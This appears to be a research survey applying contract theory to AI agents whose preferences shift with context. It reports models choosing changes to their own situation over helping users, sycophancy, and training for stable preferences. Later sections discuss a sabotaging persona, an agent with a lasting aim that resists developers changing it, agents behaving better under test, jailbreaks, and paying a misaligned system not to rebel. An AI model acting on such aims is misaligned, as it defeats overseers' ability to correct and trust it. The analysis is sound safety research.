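All these studies concern facts, judgements or advice. The most direct test of preferences comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), which describes the company's tests of that model. In earlier interviews, the model had suggested changes to its own situation, such as having a say in its training. Anthropic's researchers then asked it to choose between one of these changes and helping someone in a small way, such as saving a user several hours.

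The wording of the question varied. A neutral version asked only which outcome the model would prefer. Another began "We are on the Anthropic model welfare team". A third added a note that training may have led models to undervalue their own welfare.

| Model | Neutral question | Question from the welfare team | Question with the note about training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59% | 83% | 91% |
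| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 80% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 45% | 57% |

The figures show how often each model chose the change to its own situation. One sentence in the system card swaps the last two figures for Claude Mythos Preview, but the order here matches the card's main result and the pattern in the other models.

Telling Claude Mythos Preview who was asking shifted its answers by 24 points, but the model was otherwise consistent. When researchers asked it the same question 30 times, varying the wording and order, only 8% of its answers differed from its majority answer. It was also far less willing to give up its stronger values. When the alternative was preventing a minor harm, such as an insulting message, it chose its own welfare only 12% of the time, even when the welfare team asked. The asker seems to matter most where the model has no strong preference.

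This is context dependence in preferences, but the result doesn't show which kind. The model may have told the welfare team what such a team would like to hear, wanted the changes more when a sympathetic team asked, or inferred that a welfare team could carry them out. As with the writing tasks, choices alone can't distinguish a changed preference from a changed reading of what the situation calls for. None of the versions had an asker who would prefer that the model help the user, such as a product team, and in none was the model told that nobody would read its answer. Adding those two versions would make the test much more informative.

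Other results in the system card count against the idea that the model simply follows its evaluator. Anthropic had the model rank 3,600 tasks using several wordings of the question, such as which task seemed most enjoyable or most engaging. Its rankings correlated at 0.73 to 0.89. When the prompt asked which task was most helpful, the correlation with its usual preferences was only 0.48. A model with no preferences beyond its evaluator's would presumably prefer the most helpful tasks. In interviews, leading questions swayed Claude Mythos Preview somewhat, but less than they had swayed early Claude Opus models.

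### Remedies from economics

The yes-man can only copy a view he knows, so the boss can try hiding hers. In the supplier example, a worker who doesn't know the boss's view does best to report his own judgement, which matches hers 54% of the time, and the report is again right 70% of the time. But paying for agreement is now a weak incentive to investigate. If a guess matches the boss half the time, investigating raises the chance of agreement only from 50% to 54%, so if it costs the worker 1, the bonus for agreement has to be 1/0.04 = 25. A bonus for being right would only have to be 1/0.2 = 5, because investigating raises the chance of being right from 50% to 70%.

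The boss also has to hide her view almost completely. If the worker picks up a hint about her view that conflicts with his own judgement, he follows the hint whenever such hints are right more than 54% of the time. Fu and colleagues' labels and Parikh's "maybe?" are hints of this kind. A principal can easily leave its opinion out of a prompt, but a description of the user or the tone of a question may reveal it.

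Telling a model to resist the user's opinion is less reliable than leaving the opinion out. In a test where half the user's suggestions were correct, Shapira and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 adopted them 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the same suggestion came from a reliable source, Opus 5 accepted it 27% of the time and Sonnet 5 98%. Prompts that discouraged sycophancy lowered acceptance of suggestions from both the user and the reliable source. Leaving the opinion out avoids that trade-off, but it also removes any useful information the opinion contained.

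Collecting reports independently prevents imitation. If three workers are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, a majority vote is right 78% of the time. If the second and third copy the first, the vote is right only 70% of the time. Voting improves accuracy less when the workers are copies of one model, because they share some of their errors. In Soffer and colleagues' experiments, adding one dissenter from the models' own group who gave the right answer did not significantly reduce conformity to a wrong majority from that group.

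If the agents must discuss their answers, each one should commit to an answer first and keep it visible during the discussion. When Ni and Zou replaced Qwen3.5-4B's earlier answer with the words "(answer submitted)", the model switched to the majority's answer on 89% of questions, compared with 8% when its earlier answer was visible. This result comes from one small model, but the precaution is easy to take.

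Paying the worker based on later outcomes gives him a reason to contradict the boss. When they disagree, he is right 61% of the time and she is right 39%. If her approval is worth 1 to him, the bonus for being right must be at least 1/0.217, or about 4.6, for him to report what he thinks. He will then report his best estimate, which may not be his own judgement. If the boss were the better judge, he would repeat her view to be right, and she would learn nothing from him. Many questions also have no later outcome to base pay on, such as what to name a cat or whether someone behaved badly.

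Prendergast showed that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest, even though they then work less hard. Ewerhart and Schmitz disputed this trade-off in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, where they design "integrity contracts" that get both effort and truthful reports. The trade-off may hardly arise for a language model. Zhou and Ackerman's models performed better when the prompt told them to try hard, but no better when offered a prize they preferred, so a principal that stops rewarding agreement may lose little effort. Removing the reward won't remove a habit of agreeing that the model learned in training.

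If an agent's preferences follow its evaluator's, a bonus for accuracy has little effect, because the agent prefers whatever the evaluator prefers. The principal then has to choose the evaluator as carefully as the wording of the task. Telling the agent that its reader checks every figure might make it value careful work for its own sake, but a seller whose page the agent reads could present itself as the evaluator.

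A principal that doesn't know which kind of agent it has can ask for an answer before revealing its own view, then reveal the view, ask again and record both answers. Later, it can compare them with outcomes to check whether the changes were improvements. In the supplier example the changes would not be improvements, because a worker who is right 61% of the time when he and the boss disagree should never defer to her.

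## Can a contract work when the principal does not know which persona will act?

When users, documents and other agents supply much of what the agent reads, the principal has to choose one contract without knowing which persona will act.

### When the principal knows the odds

Suppose φ, the value the agent puts on each unit of payment, is 1 with probability q and 0.5 otherwise. A bonus of 2.5 gets careful work from the first persona and quick work from the second, so the principal earns on average

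6.75q + 3.75(1 − q).

The bonus is worth offering only if q is at least about 0.42, as with any agent that works carefully on only some of its tasks. At q = 0.8, the principal earns 6.15 with this bonus. A bonus of 5 would make both personas careful, but the principal would earn only 4.5.

If the principal could identify the persona first, it would offer 2.5 to the first persona and nothing to the second, and earn 0.8 × 6.75 + 0.2 × 5 = 6.4. Perfect detection therefore adds 0.25 per task. A test that identifies either persona correctly 90% of the time adds only about 0.09. One that is right less than about 85% of the time adds nothing, because even when it indicates the second persona, the first is still likely enough that offering the bonus earns more on average.

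Letting the agent choose between contracts doesn't help either. The principal could offer a fixed payment as an alternative to the bonus, intended for the second persona. But that persona can earn 1.25 on average by working quickly for the bonus, so it would only accept a fixed payment of at least 1.25. The principal would again earn 3.75 from that persona.

A principal that plans for the worst case offers no bonus, because its worst result is then 5, compared with 3.75 for a bonus of 2.5 and 4.5 for a bonus of 5. If the personas were more alike, offering a bonus could be better. For example, if φ never fell below 0.6, a bonus of about 4.17 would make every persona careful and earn the principal 5.25.

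### Learning the odds from results

Few principals will know q in advance, but they can estimate it from the agent's success rate. With a bonus of 2.5, that rate is 0.5 + 0.4q, which is 82% if q is 0.8 and 67% at the break-even point. After 100 tasks the standard error is about four percentage points, so the principal could tell these two cases apart.

*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) surveys a general version of this problem. In each round, the agent's type is random, with odds the principal does not know. The principal offers a contract and sees only the result. If every contract pays the agent a share of output, the principal's average loss over S rounds, compared with the best fixed share, shrinks in proportion to 1/S^(1/3), so halving the loss takes eight times as many rounds. If each contract instead sets a separate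 payment for each of ten possible results, halving the loss can take about 4,000 times as many.

Shares are easier to learn because paying slightly too much does little harm. In the worked example, a bonus of 2.6 leaves the principal only 0.09 worse off than a bonus of 2.5, whereas a bonus of 2.4 leaves it 2.95 worse off because the agent stops working carefully.

*Contracting for LLM Delegation* tried this kind of learning on mathematics problems. A simulated principal chose among 21 possible shares over 3,000 episodes and settled on one close to the theoretical best. However, the agent had already learned to best-respond and did not change while the principal learned. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) studies an agent that acts on a mistaken picture of its environment. The principal infers that picture from how the agent responds to the contracts it is offered.

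Both approaches need whatever the principal is learning about to stay the same. The odds of meeting a given persona depend on the mix of contexts, so a value of q learned from invoices may be wrong for customer complaints.

### Actions the principal has not thought of

An unfamiliar persona may also do something the principal never considered. Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, asked what payoff a principal can guarantee itself when it knows only some of the agent's possible actions and has no probabilities for the others.

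Suppose the principal knows only that the agent can work carefully, which produces 9 on average and costs the agent 1. It pays the agent a share α of the output. Careful work then gives the agent 9α − 1, and the agent will do something else only if that gives it at least as much. No action has a negative cost, so the agent's average payment must be at least 9α − 1 whatever it does. The principal keeps (1 − α)/α for each unit it pays, so its earnings are at least

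(1 − α)/α × (9α − 1) = (1 − α)(9 − 1/α).

This guarantee is greatest at α = 1/3, where it equals 4. The worst case is a free shortcut that succeeds just over 60% of the time. The shortcut gives the agent slightly more than the 2 it would get from careful work, and the principal keeps about 4. If the agent has no such shortcut and works carefully, the principal earns 6. It would earn 6.75 with a bonus of 2.5, so the guarantee lowers its payoff by 0.75 in this case.

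Carroll proved that no other single contract, however complicated, guarantees the principal more than the best fixed share. The principal knows only that the agent likes any unforeseen action it takes at least as much as the known one. To guarantee its own earnings using only this knowledge, the principal has to link them to the agent's payment, and a fixed share links the two most closely.

The worked example has only two possible results, so paying a share of output is the same as paying a bonus for success. With more results, a principal that knows every action can earn less from a share than from the best contract. In a three-result example from Dütting and colleagues' survey, the best contract earns the principal 3.5 and the best share earns 3.

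*Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem* (Kambhampati, 2022) showed that the principal can also raise its guarantee by choosing the agent's share of output at random. For example, it could pay a quarter of output with probability 4/7 and two fifths with probability 3/7, and tell the agent before the work starts which share it will receive.

| Free shortcut available to the agent | At a share of 1/4 | At a share of 2/5 | Principal's average earnings |
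|---|---|---|---|
| Produces just over 5 | Takes the shortcut, principal keeps 3.75 | Works carefully, principal keeps 5.4 | 4.46 |
| Produces just over 6.5 | Takes the shortcut, principal keeps 4.88 | Takes the shortcut, principal keeps 3.9 | 4.46 |

No other set of unforeseen actions leaves the principal with less, so the random share guarantees them 4.46 instead of 4. If a shortcut is poor enough to hurt the principal when the agent's share is low, the agent won't take it when the share is high. *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* proves that the best random scheme still uses only shares.

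### When the agent discounts its share

Carroll's agent counts every unit of payment in full. If it values payment at φ instead, careful work gives it 9φα − 1, and the guarantee becomes

(1 − α)(9 − 1/(φα)).

This is the same as raising the cost of careful work from 1 to 1/φ. If the principal knows only a range for φ, the lowest value determines the guarantee.

| Lowest φ the principal allows for | Guarantee from a share of 1/3 | Best share | Guarantee from the best share |
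|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 33% | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 47% | 2.5 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 67% | 1 |
| 0.11 or less | 0 | none | 0 |

Once φ falls to a ninth, even paying the agent the entire output would not compensate it for careful work. Zhou and Ackerman's experiments suggest that φ may be near zero for a prize promised in a prompt, in which case the guarantee no longer holds.

A weaker guarantee holds for every φ above zero. Suppose the principal also knows that the agent can work quickly, at no cost to itself, and produce 5 on average. The best contract in Carroll's theory then pays nothing and guarantees 5, but only because Carroll assumes that an indifferent agent does what suits the principal. An unpaid agent is indifferent between quick work and doing nothing. The principal can break the tie by giving the agent 1% of the output. Any unforeseen action that the agent prefers to quick work must then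 produce at least 5 on average, so the principal keeps at least 4.95. The size of φ doesn't matter because φ scales the agent's payment from both actions equally.

The token share fails if a persona likes a bad action for its own sake. With φ = 1, a liking worth 0.05 can outweigh 1% of 5. Larger shares withstand stronger likings. If the agent might enjoy an unforeseen action as much as a payment of 1, the best guarantee based on careful work falls from 4 to 2.5, and it disappears when the enjoyment is worth 8. Carroll warns that his model doesn't suit agents that could gain a great deal privately from harming the principal, such as by stealing all the output. The same warning applies to a persona that wants to do damage.

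### Agents that learn and make mistakes

Every guarantee so far assumes that the agent picks its best action. In *Algorithmic Contract Theory* (2024), Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen thought it reasonable to expect "hyper-rationality" from programmed AI agents. Their 2026 survey is more cautious and lists shifting assumptions about rationality as a challenge for future work.

Lin and Chen (2025), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, replaced the perfectly rational agent with one that learns from repeated dealings. They measured its mistakes by regret, which is how much more it would have earned by following the best fixed rule throughout. If the regret averages δ per round, the agent behaves like one that makes a single choice and falls short of its best response by δ on average. The principal can secure what it would earn from a perfectly rational agent, minus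 an amount proportional to the square root of δ.

The worked example shows where the square root comes from. At the minimum bonus of 2.5, a tiny mistake is enough to make the agent work quickly. The principal can raise the bonus to widen the gap between the agent's payoffs from careful and quick work. *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses* (2025) does this for an agent that, among the choices close to its best, makes the one most harmful to the principal. If the agent never accepts a loss above 0.1, a bonus just over 2.75 keeps it careful, and the principal earns about 6.5.

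An agent whose mistakes are 0.1 only on average is more dangerous because some of them can be large. The principal's best bonus is about 3.4, but the agent may still work quickly on 27% of tasks, and the principal is guaranteed only 5.2. If the average mistake falls tenfold to 0.01, the principal is guaranteed 6.24, so the principal's loss falls only about threefold, from 1.54 to 0.51. If the average mistake is above roughly 0.13, the principal does better with no bonus.

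Learning can also make an agent exploitable. Many common learning algorithms mostly choose the action that has given the best results so far. Lin and Chen constructed a case, involving information instead of payments, in which a principal gains significantly more from such an agent than from a fully rational one. If the agent meets a stricter condition, called no-swap-regret, the principal can gain little more than it would from a fully rational agent.

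These results don't cover an unknown persona. Lin and Chen assume that the principal knows the agent's utility function and that the agent has no private information, but a hidden φ is private information. Low regret also means little if the agent's objective changes between rounds, because its past payoffs measure an objective it no longer has.

### Unknown costs and better evidence

When the contract is with the company that runs the agent, φ is close to 1 and the main unknown is the company's costs. *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) studies a customer who pays for text from an advanced model and can't see whether the company used a cheaper one. The customer knows how often each model produces good text, but knows only an upper limit on how much more the advanced model costs to run.

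Their solution is to set the payments as if the difference in cost were at its limit. In the worked example, if careful work might cost anything up to 1.2, the bonus becomes 1.2/0.4 = 3, and the principal earns 6.3 instead of 6.75. Saig and colleagues proved that the best contracts of this kind correspond to statistical tests. The principal treats good results as evidence of the advanced model, and the lowest average payment is

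b / (1 − ρ),

where b is the limit on the cost difference and ρ is the rate of false alarms divided by the rate of correct detections. In the worked example, ρ is 0.5/0.9 = 5/9. With b = 1 the average payment is 2.25, which is what a bonus of 2.5 comes to under careful work.

Saig and colleagues computed contracts for three sizes of Llama 2 and Code Llama models from benchmark scores and estimated electricity use. The payment was about 15% higher when the costs were unknown, on two sets of programming problems and on a conversation benchmark. The easier programming problems required larger payments because the models' success rates were closer together, which made the results weaker evidence of which model had done the work. The researchers acknowledge that benchmarks don't reflect the full variety of real requests.

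The premium is small because the range of possible costs was narrow, but the range may be wide for personas. If φ can be between 0.5 and 1, the cost of careful work measured in payment can be between 1 and 2, and the principal earns less by offering a bonus that covers the whole range than by offering none.

The principal can shrink the bonus by gathering better evidence. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) lets the principal commit in advance to which results it will pay to inspect further before it settles the payment. Suppose an inspection costs 0.3 and exposes 80% of the successes that came from quick work, without ever rejecting careful work. The principal inspects every success and pays only if the work passes. Careful work now earns the bonus 90% of the time and quick work only 10% of the time, so the smallest bonus is 1/(0.8φ), which is 2.5 when φ is 0.5.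 That one contract makes both personas careful and earns

9 − 0.9 × 2.5 − 0.9 × 0.3 = 6.48.

This is slightly more than the 6.4 the principal could get by identifying the persona perfectly without inspecting the work. If φ is below about 0.3, even this contract earns the principal less than offering no bonus.

### What is left when payments fail

If the agent ignores payment, the principal can still limit what it is able to do. *Agent Contracts* describes a contract that prohibits the agent from exceeding a resource budget, requires it to meet a quality threshold, and ends the task automatically if it violates these terms. These limits don't depend on φ, as long as software outside the model enforces them.

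Limits also reduce the principal's earnings in ordinary use. Suppose that barring the agent from deleting or sending files lowers earnings from 5 to 4.5 per task, but that without the limit a rare persona causes a loss of 100 when it appears. The limit is worth having if that persona appears in more than about one task in 200. A contract based on payment can't replace the limit, because the persona doesn't want the payment.

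Checking results is useful even without a bonus, because the principal can have failed work redone. In the worked example, quick work succeeds half the time. If a second attempt costs 0.5 and succeeds or fails independently of the first, the principal earns 7.25 on average, more than with the best bonus. If the two attempts' failures have a correlation of 0.5, as they might with copies of one model, the principal earns 6 on average. Redoing work only helps if the principal can recognise and undo the failure, so it works for an unsent report but not for a payment to the wrong account.

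The remaining option is to test the agent before relying on it. A principal considering a bonus can compare success rates on the same tasks with and without the bonus, which measures what *Incentive-Responsive Agents* calls elasticity. Finding a rare persona takes more trials. If a persona appears in one task in 200, the principal needs about 600 trials for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

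The trials have to use the same system prompts, documents and session lengths as the agent's actual work. Six hundred short questions in a fresh chat would mostly test the default persona. Changing the system prompt or the model changes the odds of each persona acting, so the principal has to repeat the trials after each change.

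## Can training give a model stable preferences, and should it?

Testing an agent in every kind of context is slow and has to be repeated when the prompt or the model changes. The alternative is to train the agent until it has the preferences the contract assumes. Developers can do this because they control the weights. Some also sell fine-tuning, which lets customers train a copy of the model further on their own examples.

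### Training towards a chosen utility function

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, used such a service on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They first had it play three games, each with six sets of payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains by defecting against a cooperator. In this study's version, one player moved first and the other saw the move. In the trust game, one player can invest money with another, who then shares the proceeds or keeps them. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a split and the other accepts it or rejects it, which leaves both with almost nothing.

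GPT-4o cooperated as first mover in the prisoner's dilemma 97% of the time, compared with 30% for people in an earlier experiment. People's rate ranged from 18% to 43% depending on the payoffs, while GPT-4o's stayed between 94% and 100%. Raising the stated value of a point from 50 cents to $5,000 made no difference, and a prompt describing the model as self-interested did not make its choices follow the payoffs. But two small reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, almost never cooperated even without extra training, so some language models respond more strongly to payoffs than GPT-4o does.

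The researchers then trained one copy of GPT-4o to be self-interested, counting only its own expected payoff, and another to be "Kantian", with the utility function

u = (1 − κ) × (own payoff, given what it expects the other player to do) + κ × (own payoff if the other player followed the same strategy),

where κ is 0.5. Suppose both players get 81 if they cooperate and 38 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 90 and a lone cooperator 34. A self-interested second mover whose partner has cooperated defects, because 90 is more than 81. The Kantian player also asks what would happen if everyone did that. It would get 34 when moving first and 90 when moving second, or 62 on average, compared with 81 if everyone returned cooperation. With equal weights on the two parts, it cooperates.

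For each copy, the researchers generated 400 prisoner's dilemmas and worked out the best strategy against a player who cooperates as often as people do. They then trained the copy to reproduce the calculation and the answer. Neither copy was trained on the other two games.

| | People | GPT-4o | Self-interested copy | Kantian copy | A perfectly self-interested player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% | 0% |
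| Shares the proceeds in the trust game | 33% | 95% | 55% | 88% | 0% |
| Accepts an unequal split in the ultimatum game | 91% | 92% | 56% | 49% | 100% |

Training completely changed how the model played as second mover in the prisoner's dilemma, but the utility function carried over only partly to its other choices. In the ultimatum game, the self-interested copy refused every offer of 15 points, although refusing left it with 10. According to Lu and colleagues, a Kantian player would propose an unequal split and accept any offer, but the Kantian copy always proposed an equal split and refused about half of the unequal offers. Even in the prisoner's dilemma, the self-interested copy always cooperated as first mover. With one set of payoffs, it did so although, by its own stated expectations, defecting was worth about 50 points and cooperating about 28. The researchers suspect that their training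 examples included too many games in which cooperating first was the best move.

Lu and colleagues also asked the models about self-driving cars that must sacrifice either their passengers or a larger number of pedestrians. The self-interested copy's willingness to buy a car that saves the most lives averaged 20 out of 100 in a scenario where it rode with a family member and 87.5 where it rode with a coworker. Lu and colleagues interpret this difference as self-interest responding to personal stakes. That is doubtful, because the utility function used in the training has no term for relatives, and the same copy expressed no interest in a car that would protect it and its family member. The Kantian copy's answers in the same two scenarios were steady, at 66 and 67, but the untrained model's were nearly as steady, at 66 and 71.

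The pricing experiment is more relevant to contracts because it varied only the prompt. Two copies of a model set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. One prompt stressed protecting long-run profit, and the other mentioned that undercutting a rival increases sales. With these payoffs, the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.93.

| Model playing against itself | Price, long-run profit prompt | Price, undercutting prompt | Gap |
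|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.84 | 1.53 | 0.31 |
| Self-interested copy | 1.73 | 1.48 | 0.25 |
| Kantian copy | 1.64 | 1.44 | 0.20 |

The training would give a principal an agent whose behaviour depends somewhat less on the prompt. It reduced the effect of the prompt's wording by about a fifth in one copy and a third in the other, though there were only three runs per condition. Some of the remaining effect may be compatible with fixed preferences, since a firm that meets the same rival repeatedly can reasonably charge more if it expects the rival to do the same.

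### Copying behaviour from one prompt to another

Consistency training takes the model's behaviour under one prompt as the standard and trains the model to behave the same way when irrelevant text surrounds the request. It doesn't need a utility function. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions. The first takes the model's answer to a plain question and trains the model to give the same answer when the user adds, for example, "I like answer A, but what do you think?" The second trains the model's activations on the altered prompt to match those on the plain one.

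The table shows how often three of the five models resisted a wrong answer suggested by the user.

| Model | Before training | After training on answers | After training on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

Scores on ordinary knowledge questions changed little. The researchers also trained the models to resist jailbreaks, texts designed to make a model comply with a harmful request. Training on answers reduced the success rate of one set of jailbreaks against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the share of harmless requests that look harmful that the model answered also fell, from 98% to 73%. With training on activations, it still answered 95% of those requests, but 52% of the jailbreaks still worked.

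These experiments concern facts and refusals, but a developer could use the same method on preferences, training U(x, c) in every context c to match U(x, c₀) in a chosen context c₀. Trhlik and colleagues found that a question with no task around it, which seems the natural choice for c₀, produced rankings unusually far from those in most other contexts. The developer would also have to decide which differences between contexts are irrelevant. Working on a school essay shouldn't change how much the model values a life, but learning that the user is a child should change some of its choices.

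### Training a character

Character training starts from a written description of the character a model should have. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) uses a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements for each of 11 personas, including a humorous one, a loving one and one that secretly sabotages the user. A larger model answered questions with the constitution in its prompt, and the researchers trained three small open models to prefer those answers to their own. The trained models then wrote descriptions of themselves and held conversations with themselves, and the researchers trained them further on both.

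To measure the effect, the researchers told a model to choose one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", and adopt it without naming it. Another model judged which trait the reply displayed. Repeating this across about 150 traits gave a ranking of the traits for each model. Before training, the three models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44. After training on the loving constitution, it was 0.87.

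The new character also persisted under some pressure. The researchers let the original model write a first reply, then asked the trained model to continue. A classifier that tried to identify the persona from the second reply scored 0.95 (1 is perfect) for two of the models and 0.86 for the third. When the self-written material was left out of training, the scores were between 0.66 and 0.84. Character training also held up better, on average, than a system prompt when users told the model to stop role-playing. All three models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the traits describe how a model comes across more than which outcomes it would choose.

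Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, combined a constitution with a utility function. Theirs describes an agent that is "risk-averse, not timid" about its own resources and values x dollars at

u(x) = −e^(−0.01x).

For a coin flip that pays $100 or nothing, the average of e^(−0.01x) is 0.684, the same as for a guaranteed $38. The agent should therefore choose a guaranteed $40 over the coin flip, but the coin flip over a guaranteed $37. Under this function, the agent's attitude to a gamble does not depend on how much it already owns, so news about its bank balance should not change its choice.

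The researchers used character training on four models, with open-ended situations such as personal finance or emergencies, then tested them on menus of gambles, a format excluded from that training. For comparison, they trained other copies on such menus. They then changed the test by hiding the decision inside a larger piece of work, removing the menu or replacing the numbers with words such as "likely". On these tests, the best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for the copies trained on menus. On the two Gemma models, training on menus did as well or better. The researchers tried 12 constitutions per model, and picking the best one makes the method look better than it is. One Gemma model also became too cautious, rejecting good bets near the point of indifference.

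As a side effect, training made all four models more inclined to prefer a smaller reward now to a larger one later. An agent that discounts delayed payment needs a bigger bonus, so training that fixes one preference can make a contract more expensive by changing another.

### How long a trained character lasts

A character has to stay consistent through long conversations and any later training. *OSPD* (2026) reports that models taught to play a character by imitating example dialogues fell from 82 to 60 in persona consistency between turn 10 and turn 60. Models that learned from their own long conversations lost only 5.2 points.

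Later training is a greater threat to stable preferences. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) measured how reliably models repeat an answer when asked the same question under the same persona. Training on insecure code reduced this stability by 75% on average, and training on secure code, meant as a harmless control, reduced it by 60%. Most answers that changed after the secure-code training moved by only one point on the rating scale. But a customer who fine-tunes a model for an unrelated purpose may lose some of the stability the developer trained into it.

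### What developers aim for

Anthropic and OpenAI both train their models towards a character they have described, though neither discloses the full method. Maiya and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of cultivating traits "like curiosity, open-mindedness, and thoughtfulness", and OpenAI's Model Spec, which lists the behaviour the company wants. A principal who knows that an agent has such traits still knows little about its exchange rates, and can't tell, for example, how large a bonus will make it check its work.

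Evidence on whether models meet these aims is mixed. In Shen and colleagues' consulting tasks, groups of Claude Opus 4.1 instances followed Anthropic's published principles much less closely than a single instance did, but the difference nearly disappeared with Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Mythos Preview's choices about its own treatment still depended on who was asking.

### The case for stable preferences

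Stable preferences make an agent predictable. The principal can measure once how much the agent dislikes careful work, set a bonus to match, and keep it. Suppose it takes 100 trials to estimate the agent's success rate, and the principal uses the agent in 20 kinds of context. If the agent's preferences vary with context, the principal has to run 2,000 trials instead of 100. But predictability also helps anyone trying to exploit the agent. A seller who discovers how to tempt one copy can tempt all of them, in every context. This is a reason to keep testing after deployment, but hardly a reason to favour variable preferences, because a seller who writes part of the context can exploit those too.

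Evaluations are also more useful if the agent behaves the same way in deployment as it did in the test. But training can produce stability that holds only in situations that resemble the test. When Dhoot and colleagues removed the menu, the copies trained on menus often answered in the format they had learned and staked the whole budget on the gamble. Their risk aversion would have looked stable to anyone who tested them only on menus. Evaluators can guard against this by keeping some formats out of training, as Dhoot and colleagues did.

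People also find it easier to trust a system that doesn't change its position from one day to the next. But a confident system can give the same wrong advice every time, and its consistency may persuade users not to check. So stable preferences justify trust only if someone has checked what those preferences are.

### The case against

One set of values will suit some users badly. An agent with the utility function above would take the certain $40 for every user, including those who don't mind risk and would prefer the coin flip, which pays $50 on average. This matters in practice because the training also had some effect on the Gemma models' decisions about a user's money.

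A natural reply is to give the model a stable preference for serving each user's wishes. Its choices would still vary between users, but by a rule that the principal can state and test, such as adopting the user's attitude to risk. This works for money and many other things. It doesn't settle cases where users want things that harm others, because someone still has to set the limits. Users would also have less choice between models if many developers chose similar constitutions, as the convergence of Maiya and colleagues' three models suggests.

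Useful models also have to take on roles. A novelist needs a convincing murderer, and a trainee negotiator needs an opponent who bargains hard. Defenders of stability can answer that a model could keep its own preferences while playing a role, just as an actor playing a murderer doesn't want anyone dead. Current models may not do this, since Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of preferences common to all the personas that Gemma played.

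The most serious objection is that a stable objective may be the wrong one. Irpan and colleagues warn that their method can make a model consistently unsafe if its behaviour on the plain prompt was already unsafe. Maiya and colleagues' method worked for a saboteur persona as well as a loving one, and a character that resists instructions to drop it also resists a principal trying to correct it with a prompt. Copies of a model that share the same wrong objective can't catch each other's misconduct. Unlike an agent whose aims vary, a capable agent that wanted the same thing in every context would also have a lasting aim to protect, and so a reason to prevent its developers from changing it.

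One reply is that a constant fault is easier to find than an occasional one. A few dozen trials will reveal that an agent that always works quickly fails about half its tasks, while a rare persona can take hundreds of trials to find. This assumes that the agent doesn't behave better when it recognises a test. Developers can also retrain the weights. Even harmless fine-tuning has been found to disturb a persona, which suggests that current models don't strongly resist retraining. This makes it easier to correct a wrong objective, but also harder to preserve a right one.

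Another reply is to choose a stable preference that limits the damage if the rest of the training fails. Dhoot and colleagues build on a proposal by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill to make AI systems averse to risk, so that people could pay a badly motivated system to cooperate. Suppose that rebelling would give an agent unlimited resources with probability p and nothing otherwise. With the utility function above, its expected utility from rebelling is −(1 − p), and a certain payment of

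−100 × ln(1 − p) dollars

would be worth the same to it. This comes to about $1 if p is 1%, $69 if p is 50% and $230 if p is 90%. An agent indifferent to risk that saw a 1% chance of gaining a billion dollars would want ten million. The proposal depends on the risk aversion surviving whatever made the other values go wrong, and on the agent believing that people will pay. The uneven results across the four models show that developers can't yet count on the first condition.

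### Stable values with a flexible manner

Much of the disagreement concerns different things that could be stable. Values are the agent's ranking of outcomes and its exchange rates between them, while manner covers its tone, style and assumed character. Suppose an agent's utility from outcome x, delivered in manner m in context c, is

U = V(x) + S(m, c).

The agent can be playful with one user and formal with another because S depends on the context. But when two outcomes are delivered in the same manner, the agent's choice between them depends only on V, which the principal can use to calculate a bonus. The instructions for a task can also vary, as long as they change which outcomes are available and not what each is worth.

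A persona's manner and its decisions can't always be separated. When asked where to buy steroids, five of Maiya and colleagues' personas declined to help, each in its own voice, so only the manner varied. But their "nonchalant" persona reminds users that most things aren't a big deal, which would change the advice given to a user who describes chest pain.

Training can at least make a model's competence steadier without reducing its range. *PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested models on mathematics problems under 16 personas, such as experts and people in various jobs. It then compared ordinary training on problems with checkable answers to training that also put a random persona in each problem's prompt.

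| Training | Accuracy under worst persona | Accuracy under best persona | Role-play score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 28.6% | 46.0% | 3.19 |
| Checkable answers | 34.0% | 49.6% | 3.06 |
| Checkable answers with mixed personas | 41.0% | 48.6% | 3.41 |

Ordinary training raised accuracy but weakened role-play. Mixing personas into the training halved the gap between the best and worst persona, from 15.6 points to 7.6, and also improved role-play. In Oh and colleagues' simplified theory, reward multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor for every persona. If that factor is 10, a persona that solves 30% of problems rises to 81% and one that solves 50% rises to 91%. The personas converge because the same answer is right for all of them. Questions of value have no such shared answer unless a developer specifies one, as a constitution is meant to do.

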